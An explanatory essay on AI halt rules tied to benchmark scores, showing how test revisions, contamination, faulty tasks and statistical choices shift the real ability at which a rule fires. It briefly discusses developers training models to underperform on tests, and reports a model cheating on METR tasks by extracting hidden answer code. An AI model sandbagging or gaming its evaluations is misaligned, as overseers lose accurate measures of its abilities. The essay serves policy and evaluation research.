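# Fixed and revisable tests in automatic AI halt rules

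## What an automatic halt rule contains and where the test version matters

An automatic halt rule, or halt trigger, requires an AI developer to stop training or deploying a model once the model reaches a stated score on a stated test. Training builds a model's abilities from data and computing power. Deployment means putting the model to use, whether by selling access to it or by using it for the developer's own work. The people who write the rule decide in advance when to halt by choosing the test and the score, so nobody has to make that decision on the day.

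Researchers have proposed halts tied to test results since at least 2023. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work, and they resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, by the count of the think tank IFP, asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (the use of AI systems to build better AI systems). Detailed proposals followed between August and December.

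As AI improves, existing tests become less useful, and test makers change them. Anyone who ties a legal consequence to a test score therefore has to decide what happens to the rule when the test changes.

### The parts of a halt trigger

A hypothetical halt clause reads, "Training stops if a model scores 70% or more on test T." To apply it, a regulator would need to know the danger it addresses, the test suite, how to run and score the tests, the written threshold and the consequence. The clause specifies only the written threshold precisely.

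The danger is the reason for the rule. Suppose T consists of computer-security tasks, and the legislators fear a model that can break into hospital networks, but the clause doesn't mention hospitals or break-ins. That omission does little harm while T is new. It matters once somebody proposes a replacement for T, because the danger is the only standard for judging whether the replacement serves the same purpose.

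A test suite is a set of tasks together with their instructions, tools and scoring method. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses "evaluation" in a similarly broad way, to mean the complete process of measuring a model's performance, including test conditions and grading. The definition needs to be this broad because all of these elements can affect the score. A model that gets ten attempts at each task and a tool for running code will usually outscore the same model with one attempt and no tools. The scaffold, which is the software that supplies those tools and manages the model's steps, can determine whether a model scores above or below 70%. So can scoring choices, such as whether to give partial credit and how to treat tasks found to have wrong answer keys.

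It also matters who runs the test, because a developer that wants to keep training has a reason to test its model weakly, or even to train it to underperform. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that auditors could probably catch deliberate underperformance, for instance by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing what it can then do. The evaluation organization METR compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that seven included commitments to draw out a model's full capabilities.

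The last part of the rule is the consequence. In the invented clause, "training stops" could mean this training run or every run at the company. The clause also lacks a condition for restarting, which *Coordinated Pausing* includes.

### Fixed and current editions

Even a clause with all six parts filled in leaves "test T" ambiguous. Test makers correct faulty tasks, replace leaked questions and add harder ones, so "test T" can mean either the version that existed when the rule took effect or the version that is current when a model is tested.

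On the first reading, T is a fixed version of the test. Later editions have no legal effect until the legislature or agency that wrote the rule amends it, so that body keeps control. The old edition's faults also remain. If its questions end up in training data, a high score on it still stops training, even if the score has become a poor measure of ability.

On the second reading, control passes to whoever publishes T, which may be a university group, a nonprofit or a company that builds models itself. The publisher may never have intended to regulate anyone, but each routine correction now changes a legal duty without a vote or public notice. A legislature could avoid both outcomes by requiring an agency to approve each new edition before it takes effect. The agency would then have control, and how much would depend on how freely it could reject an edition.

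None of this shows in the number. A reader who checks the statute book ten years later will find 70% in the same place.

### The effective threshold

A revision can change the effective threshold, which is the level of real ability at which a model reaches the written threshold on the version of the test in use. Let f(a, v) be the average score of a model with ability a on version v of the test, and suppose that more able models score higher. With a written threshold c, the trigger fires when f(a, v) ≥ c, and the effective threshold is the smallest a that satisfies this inequality. The text of the rule fixes c, but the effective threshold also depends on v.

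Suppose the first edition of T has 100 tasks and a model solves 72 of them, including the 30 easiest, so training stops. The publisher then replaces those 30 tasks with harder ones, because every leading model solves them and they can no longer be used to compare models. The same model solves three of the new tasks. Its score is now 45%, and training may continue. The publisher had a sound technical reason for the revision, but it made the effective threshold much higher without any change to the model or the rule.

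The effective threshold can fall just as easily. A better scaffold lowers it by raising every model's score. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, has the same effect and can occur even when the version is fixed. Fixing the version therefore protects the rule from the publisher's decisions but does not guarantee that the effective threshold stays the same.

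Treating ability as a single quantity is a simplification. One model may be good at finding software flaws but weak at moving through a network, while a rival has the opposite strengths. If an edition of the test has more tasks on finding flaws, the first model will score higher than the rival. A revision can therefore halt one company's model and release another's, so companies have a direct interest in what the next edition contains.

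This creates the central problem for a halt trigger. Its drafters want training to stop at a certain level of ability, but they can specify only a test score. They need a way to keep the score matched to that level as the test ages, or to ensure that any change in the level it represents is made openly by someone with the authority to do so.

### Stand-ins and safety arguments

One response is to avoid capability tests and measure something simpler, usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In a comparison of state and international rules, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that US bills often use a high training-compute threshold, along with cost or revenue, to define whom they cover. Compute has no test questions that can leak and no revised versions. But it is only a proxy for capability, and as training methods improve, the same number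 of operations yields a more capable model. The level of capability that triggers a compute rule therefore tends to rise over time, even if nobody revises the rule.

Other stand-ins have appeared this autumn. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research, with an independent auditor checking the company's disclosures. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by about a year. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this loss reflects how well a model compresses text before its later stages of training. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, groups compute caps under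 "input limits" and says they are easy to measure and agree on but fairly easy to game.

Test scores can also support a developer's argument that a model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a regime in which a company must argue convincingly that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company halts development until it has met their concerns. A developer might tell the auditors that its model scores 40% on T, well under the 70% at which experts begin to worry. A halt trigger uses the same number, but the two regimes differ when the result is missing or invalid. The developer then lacks part of its safety argument, whereas a halt trigger with no further provisions would leave it free to continue. The auditors can also ask whether T is still a good enough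 test for a low score to be reassuring, which a purely automatic rule does not allow.

Westover opposes this regime for now, arguing that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Lifland and colleagues add that a government could misuse such judgments to punish a company it dislikes, whereas a compute limit applies equally to all frontier companies and makes cheating easier to prove.

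These are good arguments for numerical rules, and they explain much of the appeal of a halt trigger, but they apply only partly to test scores. An official who can choose the test edition, the scaffold or the number of attempts has about as much room for favoritism as an auditor who weighs a safety case, and outsiders may find the favoritism harder to see.

### The position in December 2026

No law in force automatically halts AI training based on a test score. The closest equivalents are companies' own safety policies. *Common Elements* found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies published by December 2025. Meta's policy, for example, commits the company to stop development if a model reaches the policy's critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the danger.

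Most of the thresholds in these policies describe what a model could help someone do, and staff must compare those descriptions with test results. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science of risk assessment is young. The policies of xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks instead. Of those two, only Magic's also has conditions for halting development, which on paper brings it closest to a halt trigger. All twelve policies provide for their own revision, so a company can change the test that would require it to stop.

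Current law largely leaves the choice of tests to developers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and describe how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The EU AI Act itself sets a training-compute threshold, which the European Commission can amend, but crossing it brings extra duties rather than a halt.

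Recent proposals would move more of the decision to government. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing the frontier. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a general pause. The testing principle would require examination by government agencies or licensed outside organizations. It would also let the government block a release, or even internal training, that presents an "unacceptable risk to the public," a standard that relies on judgment rather than a score. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government this power but doubts that any administrative process could keep contested judgment calls out of it.

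Amodei's speed limit looks more mechanical. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The days are easy to count, but someone must still decide which models meet that description, and the proposal specifies no particular test. That decision affects how much the wait would slow AI research. Lifland estimates that it would delay full automation of the research by about two months, on the generous assumption that it applies to every incremental improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it covers each model that "advances the frontier," which leaves Anthropic to judge which models those are.

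Amodei comes closest to a halt trigger with his idea of "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. His idea has a threshold and a consequence, but to make it automatic, Congress or an agency would have to add a test, an edition of that test and a score, and replace the exception for matching safety improvements with something measurable.

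IFP's August plan also has thresholds without a test. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. Crossing a threshold would bring incentives to shift computing power and staff toward safety work or wider use of existing AI, but no requirement to stop.

Only the August proposals of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland and colleagues belong, point to a particular measure. Their simplest option is a temporary pause, which needs no test. A second would require companies to devote, for example, 70% of their compute to serving outside users and 25% to safety research whose results they publish. The government would adjust those shares based on capability measurements, so a test score would inform an official's decision but would not trigger anything automatically. Another option would cap risk at, for example, a 1% chance of existential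 catastrophe per company per month. The limit is exact, but the risk would be estimated as a weighted average of outside assessors' judgments, so whoever chose the assessors and the weights would greatly influence the result.

The remaining option restricts which models a company may use for AI research. Lifland and colleagues would prefer to allow only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine, which anyone with access to the training records can check. As a more complicated alternative, they suggest a maximum score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Exceeding the maximum would bar a model from research work without stopping its training, but the rule would otherwise have the same form as the invented clause, with a named measure and a number. If a law set a fixed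 score on whichever version of the index was current, Epoch AI could change the effective threshold by changing the benchmarks or the method of combining them. Lifland and colleagues would ideally add some private benchmarks to make the measure harder to game, and the people who maintain those benchmarks could then also change the effective threshold.

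## Why AI tests stop measuring

Tests stop giving useful results for four reasons. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Contamination lets a model recall answers instead of working them out. Faulty tasks or scoring can fail correct work or pass incomplete work. Models can also develop abilities that none of the tasks require.

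A fixed version is vulnerable to all four problems, which affect a halt trigger differently. Contamination lowers the effective threshold, while overly strict scoring raises it. An ability the test doesn't cover may not change the score at all.

### Saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a test saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish between the top-performing models. The leading scores must be too close to separate statistically and must also be approaching the test's apparent ceiling. If the scores are close together but not approaching the ceiling, the test has stagnated, and a new generation of models may spread them out again.

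To check whether the top five models can be told apart, the researchers compare the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, with the error expected from a test of n questions:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

The models count as statistically alike if s₁ − s₅ ≤ 1.96 × SE. A saturation index, exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²), converts this gap into a number between 0 and 1, where 0.7 or more counts as high.

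If the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 88%, the expected error is about 9.5 percentage points, far more than the 4-point gap, and the index is 0.84. With 10,000 questions and the same scores, the index would be 0.41. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, and in the study they tended to be less saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them in wide use. It was high for 29, nearly half, and 0.9 or more for 14. The exact share depends on the researchers' choice of error formula. They divide by √n to stop the largest tests from dominating, whereas a textbook formula would divide by n. Dividing by n would cut the index in the 400-question example from 0.84 to 0.03. When the researchers divided by n for the whole sample, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, of the five used,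 although the ranking of the benchmarks changed little.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks. It affected 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and size were the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a model that included many properties together. Benchmarks written by experts were less likely to be saturated than others of similar age.

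Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference, and the researchers advise against relying on secrecy alone. But their sample had 56 public tests and only four private ones, too few to settle the question. The index also can't show whether scores rose because models improved or because answers leaked, and secrecy can help only with leaks.

A halt trigger only needs to show whether a model is above or below one level of ability, not how the top five models rank. A saturated test can still separate a model that scores 50% from one that scores 95%. But if experts decide that the danger begins with models somewhat more capable than today's, the dangerous level lies above the test's ceiling, and no score marks it.

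### How fast scores have risen

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its interactive environments, but leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, so whoever chose the setup would have decided whether Astra crossed a threshold of, say, 80%.

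Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic fields, took longer. The best score was 8% in early 2025 and 74.2% in November 2026. The later model could use tools, which may account for part of the gain.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had to replace its tests within the year. It measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The range has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, and the next best model completed an average of 16 steps. AISI warned at the time that ranges without defenses would soon be so easy that they could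 not distinguish between the strongest models.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

AISI then moved to a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved it in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution cost $168 in model usage. AISI's chief executive had expected the range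 "to hold for a lot longer." AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so the range was somewhat easier than its designers intended.

Success on Zero Energy went from 0% to 100% between one generation of OpenAI models and the next. A rule that stopped training at a 50% success rate would have given no advance warning, because no model had scored 10% or 30% along the way. The rule would have triggered only once a model already succeeded every time.

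### Error ranges near the ceiling

METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Skilled people attempt the tasks first to establish how long each one takes. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. To estimate h precisely, METR needs many tasks around that length, including longer ones that the model usually fails, because even hundreds of successes on five-minute tasks add almost no information about h.

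Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete nearly all the tasks in METR's test suite. METR (2026) reports that the suite contained about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, even after it more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more in January. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is much further from the estimate than the lower bound because the shorter tasks show that the model is at least fairly capable, but very few tasks could show the limit of its ability.

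In such a thinly covered region, the result also depends on how the analyst fits the curve. In a March analysis, METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had no failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, which pushes its midpoint toward longer tasks, so removing them lowered the estimate.

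Leaving out the publicly available tasks had a larger effect, cutting the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, since Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. The drop could also suggest contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

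A 10-hour halt trigger would have stopped Opus 4.6 based on the published estimate, but not on the estimate from the private tasks alone. A 24-hour trigger would have stopped it only if the rule used the upper bound of 66 hours instead of the central estimate of 12. A legislature that specified only the number of hours would leave those choices to METR's statisticians. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing task suite.

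### Contamination and faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, then a standard coding test, and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI had assembled the test in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, and the company kept 500. In each problem, a model receives a description of a real issue in an open-source Python project and must change the code to resolve it. The change must pass automated checks that the model can't see.

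OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the withdrawal. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It asked at least six experienced engineers to review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

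They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Many of the checks required details that were not in the description. One problem, for example, failed any solution that lacked a function named "get_annotation." Other checks tested for features that nobody had asked the model to build.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard problems, but that is still about 82 of the full 500. If none of those 82 can be solved fairly, even a flawless programmer would score only about 84%.

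OpenAI also looked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per problem to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Such memory is most useful on the faulty tasks, because it can supply details missing from the description. One problem's checks required a setting that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's later release history in its written reasoning. The same model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

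Suppose a statute had required training to stop once a model scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified. A model that programmed very well but had never seen the problems would probably have scored below 85%, while a weaker model that had memorized the details missing from the problem descriptions could have reached it. The missing details raise the effective threshold and memorization lowers it, so nobody can work out the net effect for a given model without knowing what it remembers.

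Testers can reduce contamination by using material that did not exist when the model was trained. A company blog post, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The difference may come partly from memory and partly from harder tasks, and the two scores alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

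Scoring can also fail when the tasks are sound. METR (2026) began measuring the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. An evaluator has reason to reject such a solution because the model did not do the assigned work. But if a halt rule is meant to catch models that can break into protected systems, a model's break-in to its own test is relevant evidence, and counting every cheat as a failure would move the model further below the threshold.

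### Abilities that the tasks never called for

A test may work as designed and still fail to measure the ability that the rule's drafters are worried about. The Last Ones range had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off security alerts. In April, AISI therefore could not tell from success on the range whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

A low score can be just as uninformative. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April after getting stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so the test never measured its ability to attack those systems. A halt clause aimed at attacks on industrial plants would have recorded a failure and let training continue.

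Many older cybersecurity tests consist of isolated puzzles or already-fixed flaws. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* describes a shift during 2026 toward tests of whether a model can carry out longer operations in realistic networks. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the field was still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Slater's company sells AI-based security testing, so it has an interest in saying so, but AISI's experience supports his view. Constantin reports that on Zero Energy the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before and which a success rate alone would not have recorded.

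METR's time-horizon suite had a different gap. It consisted mainly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so it revealed little about work that calls for judgment, such as choosing what to research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader set of METR measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding in the title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

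Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new exercises. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Someone who relied on time horizons alone could have overestimated how close these models were to taking over AI research. If models' judgment improves faster than their coding, someone who relies on a coding test could make the opposite mistake.

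### The cost of replacing a test

Replacing a worn-out test with a harder one is slow and expensive. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost about $100,000. Long tasks for AI agents cost far more, largely because skilled people have to complete them to establish how long they take. Having two people work through each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time (2 × 50 × 32). That could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting failed attempts or the work of inventing the tasks.

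Even then, the results would be rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Under the same error model, averaging two successful attempts narrows this to about a factor of two, so a task rated at 32 hours might really take anywhere from 16 to 64. More attempts would help, but each one at a task this long would cost several thousand dollars or more.

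Money doesn't remove the delay, either. A 32-hour task takes a person most of a working week, and test developers must also find suitable people, fix errors and check that models can't cheat. Models improve in the meantime. They had partly saturated MirrorCode, a suite of long programming tasks from METR and Epoch AI, before it was finished. AI developers can also run short of hard enough tests for their own safety assessments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey for Opus 4.6 because models had saturated most of its autonomy tests.

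Adopting an existing test is cheaper than building one, but the test may have undiscovered faults. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI retracted the recommendation on July 8. OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. By then, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

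Those figures imply that the leading model passed some of the broken tasks. If 30% are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70% and would still need to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their checks cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix is enough.

If a regulator had followed OpenAI's advice in February and moved a halt trigger to SWE-Bench Pro, it would have needed another test by July. OpenAI would have prompted both changes, and the trigger would have covered OpenAI's own models.

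## How changing a test moves an unchanged threshold

The shift in the effective threshold after a revision depends mainly on how much harder or easier the new tasks are than the old ones. A short formula gives its size.

### The score formula

Item response theory, a statistical method for analyzing tests, places test-takers and tasks on one scale. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty b, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

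p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Its chance is about 73% if the task is one unit easier and 88% if it is two units easier. The units have no everyday meaning, but each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every task by about 2.7.

A model's expected score on a suite of n tasks is the average of these chances:

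S(θ) = [σ(θ − b₁) + σ(θ − b₂) + … + σ(θ − bₙ)] / n

If the written threshold is c, the effective threshold is the ability at which S(θ) = c. Only one ability satisfies this equation, because a more able model always has a higher expected score. The legislature chooses c, but the people who maintain the suite choose the tasks and therefore every value of b.

Suppose a suite has 60 easy tasks with b = 0 and 40 hard tasks with b = 2, and a rule halts training at a score of 70%. A model with θ = 2.0 has an 88% chance on each easy task and a 50% chance on each hard one. Its expected score is 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 73%, so training stops. The publisher then replaces 30 of the easy tasks with hard ones. The same model's expected score is now 0.3 × 88% + 0.7 × 50%, or about 61%, so the rule no longer halts training.

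| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks (b = 0) | 60 | 30 |
| Hard tasks (b = 2) | 40 | 70 |
| Expected score of a model with θ = 2.0 | 73% | 61% |
| Ability needed to score 70% | 1.83 | 2.43 |

Every model with an ability between 1.83 and 2.43 would have to stop under the old suite but not under the new one. A model at the old effective threshold solves 46% of the hard tasks, compared with 61% for a model at the new one. To keep the effective threshold at 1.83, the legislature would have to lower the written threshold to about 58%. Calculating that figure requires good estimates of the tasks' difficulty.

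The number of tasks that change matters less than their difficulty. The publisher could replace all 100 tasks without moving the effective threshold if each new task was exactly as hard as the one it replaced, but repairing a handful of tasks can move it noticeably. Suppose that three easy tasks and two hard ones contain errors that make every answer fail. A model then needs an ability of 2.05 to score 70%, and repairing the five tasks lowers that to 1.83. If the written threshold were 90%, the same repair would lower the effective threshold from 4.12 to 3.38, more than three times as far, because a model near the maximum score needs a lot of extra ability to gain another percentage point.

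The formula assumes that models differ in only one kind of ability and that every model's chance of success falls at the same rate as tasks get harder. METR's published method instead fits a separate slope, or rate, for each model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the two approaches on METR's results for 26 models and 228 tasks. A single shared slope better predicted results on unseen tasks by 11 of 12 measures. METR's analysis in March also favored a shared slope. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide, at least for software tasks of this kind.

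### METR's January 2026 revision

METR's time horizons are the best-documented example of a widely used AI measure being revised. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR published old and new estimates for the same models, which makes this revision easier to follow than the update that came in November.

METR changed the suite as part of ordinary maintenance. It generally removed or changed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring contained errors or models could easily cheat on them. The tasks it added came from an existing collection and had passed its quality checks after the original suite came out.

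Of the 53 changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long a person needs, and 13 got both. A new time estimate can change a model's time horizon even if the task and the model's answers stay the same. If METR decides that a task takes eight hours rather than four, every model that solves it looks more capable. Such judgments matter most for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

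METR listed both estimates for seven models. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version 0314 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, version 1106 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
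| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Under a rule that halts training at a time horizon of 200 minutes, GPT-5 would have passed on the old suite and been stopped on the new one, although OpenAI had not changed the model. The rule would have given a definite answer each time, even though both of GPT-5's ranges include 200 minutes and so neither suite could establish with confidence which side of the threshold the model was on.

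A legislature could keep the revision from changing the result for GPT-5 by using one end of the range. A rule based on the upper bound would have stopped GPT-5 under both suites, and one based on the lower bound would have stopped it under neither. But the revision could still change the result for another model. The upper bound for o3 rose from 165 minutes to 201, so a 200-minute rule based on upper bounds would have stopped o3 only after the revision.

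A halt at five minutes would have stopped both versions of GPT-4 under the old suite and neither under the new one. The revision therefore raised the effective threshold for a rule written at five minutes, but it lowered the threshold for a rule written at 200 minutes. Anyone assessing the revision's effect on a particular rule would have had to check it near that rule's own threshold.

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the added tasks probably follow a slightly different pattern of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. It considers the new suite better overall and "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated." That is a sensible decision for a research group, and the revision clearly helped by lowering the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from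 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But under a law tied to the current version of the test, the same decision would have changed who had to stop training.

The revision also changed the estimated speed of progress. Among models released since 2023, time horizons doubled every 165 days under the old suite and every 131 days under the new one. A regulator predicting when models would reach a threshold three doublings away would have moved the date more than three months earlier. The new rate lies within the confidence interval for the old one, but METR cautions that this is less reassuring than it seems, because the intervals describe how much results would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks.

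### What a threshold in minutes requires

METR's measure uses minutes instead of percentages, but the score formula can also be used to explain how a threshold in minutes moves. Let g(t) be the typical difficulty of a task that takes a person t minutes. A model has an even chance of completing a task of length h when its ability equals g(h), so a rule with a written threshold of H minutes has an effective threshold of g(H). The legislature chooses H, but the estimate of g depends on the tasks in the suite.

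METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as large a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and found that it was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI model, a typical 30-minute task in METR's suite is only slightly harder than a typical 3-minute one.

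A legislature that raised its threshold tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, would therefore demand little extra ability, but raising it tenfold again, to 5 hours, would demand much more.

The flat stretch also makes estimates within it unstable. When Nguyen and Fithian recalculated time horizons with the flexible curve, using the same tasks and model outputs, the estimates for some models in the range of 2 to 15 minutes moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. They also calculated each model's ability without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's published estimates. METR's measure may therefore track ability well even where the conversion to minutes is doubtful, but a halt rule written in minutes would depend on that conversion.

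Nobody has measured g beyond 30 hours, where METR's suite ends. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate. If a law set a threshold of 100 hours today, the people who later wrote the first 100-hour tasks would determine how capable a model had to be to reach it.

### Changes that leave the tasks alone

The effective threshold can also move while every task stays the same. In early March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the way it fitted its curves. Its software was supposed to find the curve that best matched each model's successes and failures. Instead, it balanced that match against a penalty on steep slopes:

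10 × (fit to the data) − β²

The penalty made all the curves slightly too gentle, which inflated the time horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% reduction would have moved a model with an estimate just under 250 minutes below a 200-minute threshold.

METR was right to correct the mistake, and few people would want a law to preserve it. But the correction, a change to one setting in a statistical program, would have released some models from a halt. A statute that fixed the list of tasks but not the calculation would not have prevented this.

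Deciding which results to count can matter more. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate falls by 40% without the public tasks, while most other models' estimates change by only 5% to 10%. METR traced the drop almost entirely to RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved. A regulator could reasonably exclude public tasks to guard against contamination. Here that would have helped one company far more than its competitors, and the regulator might not have known this beforehand.

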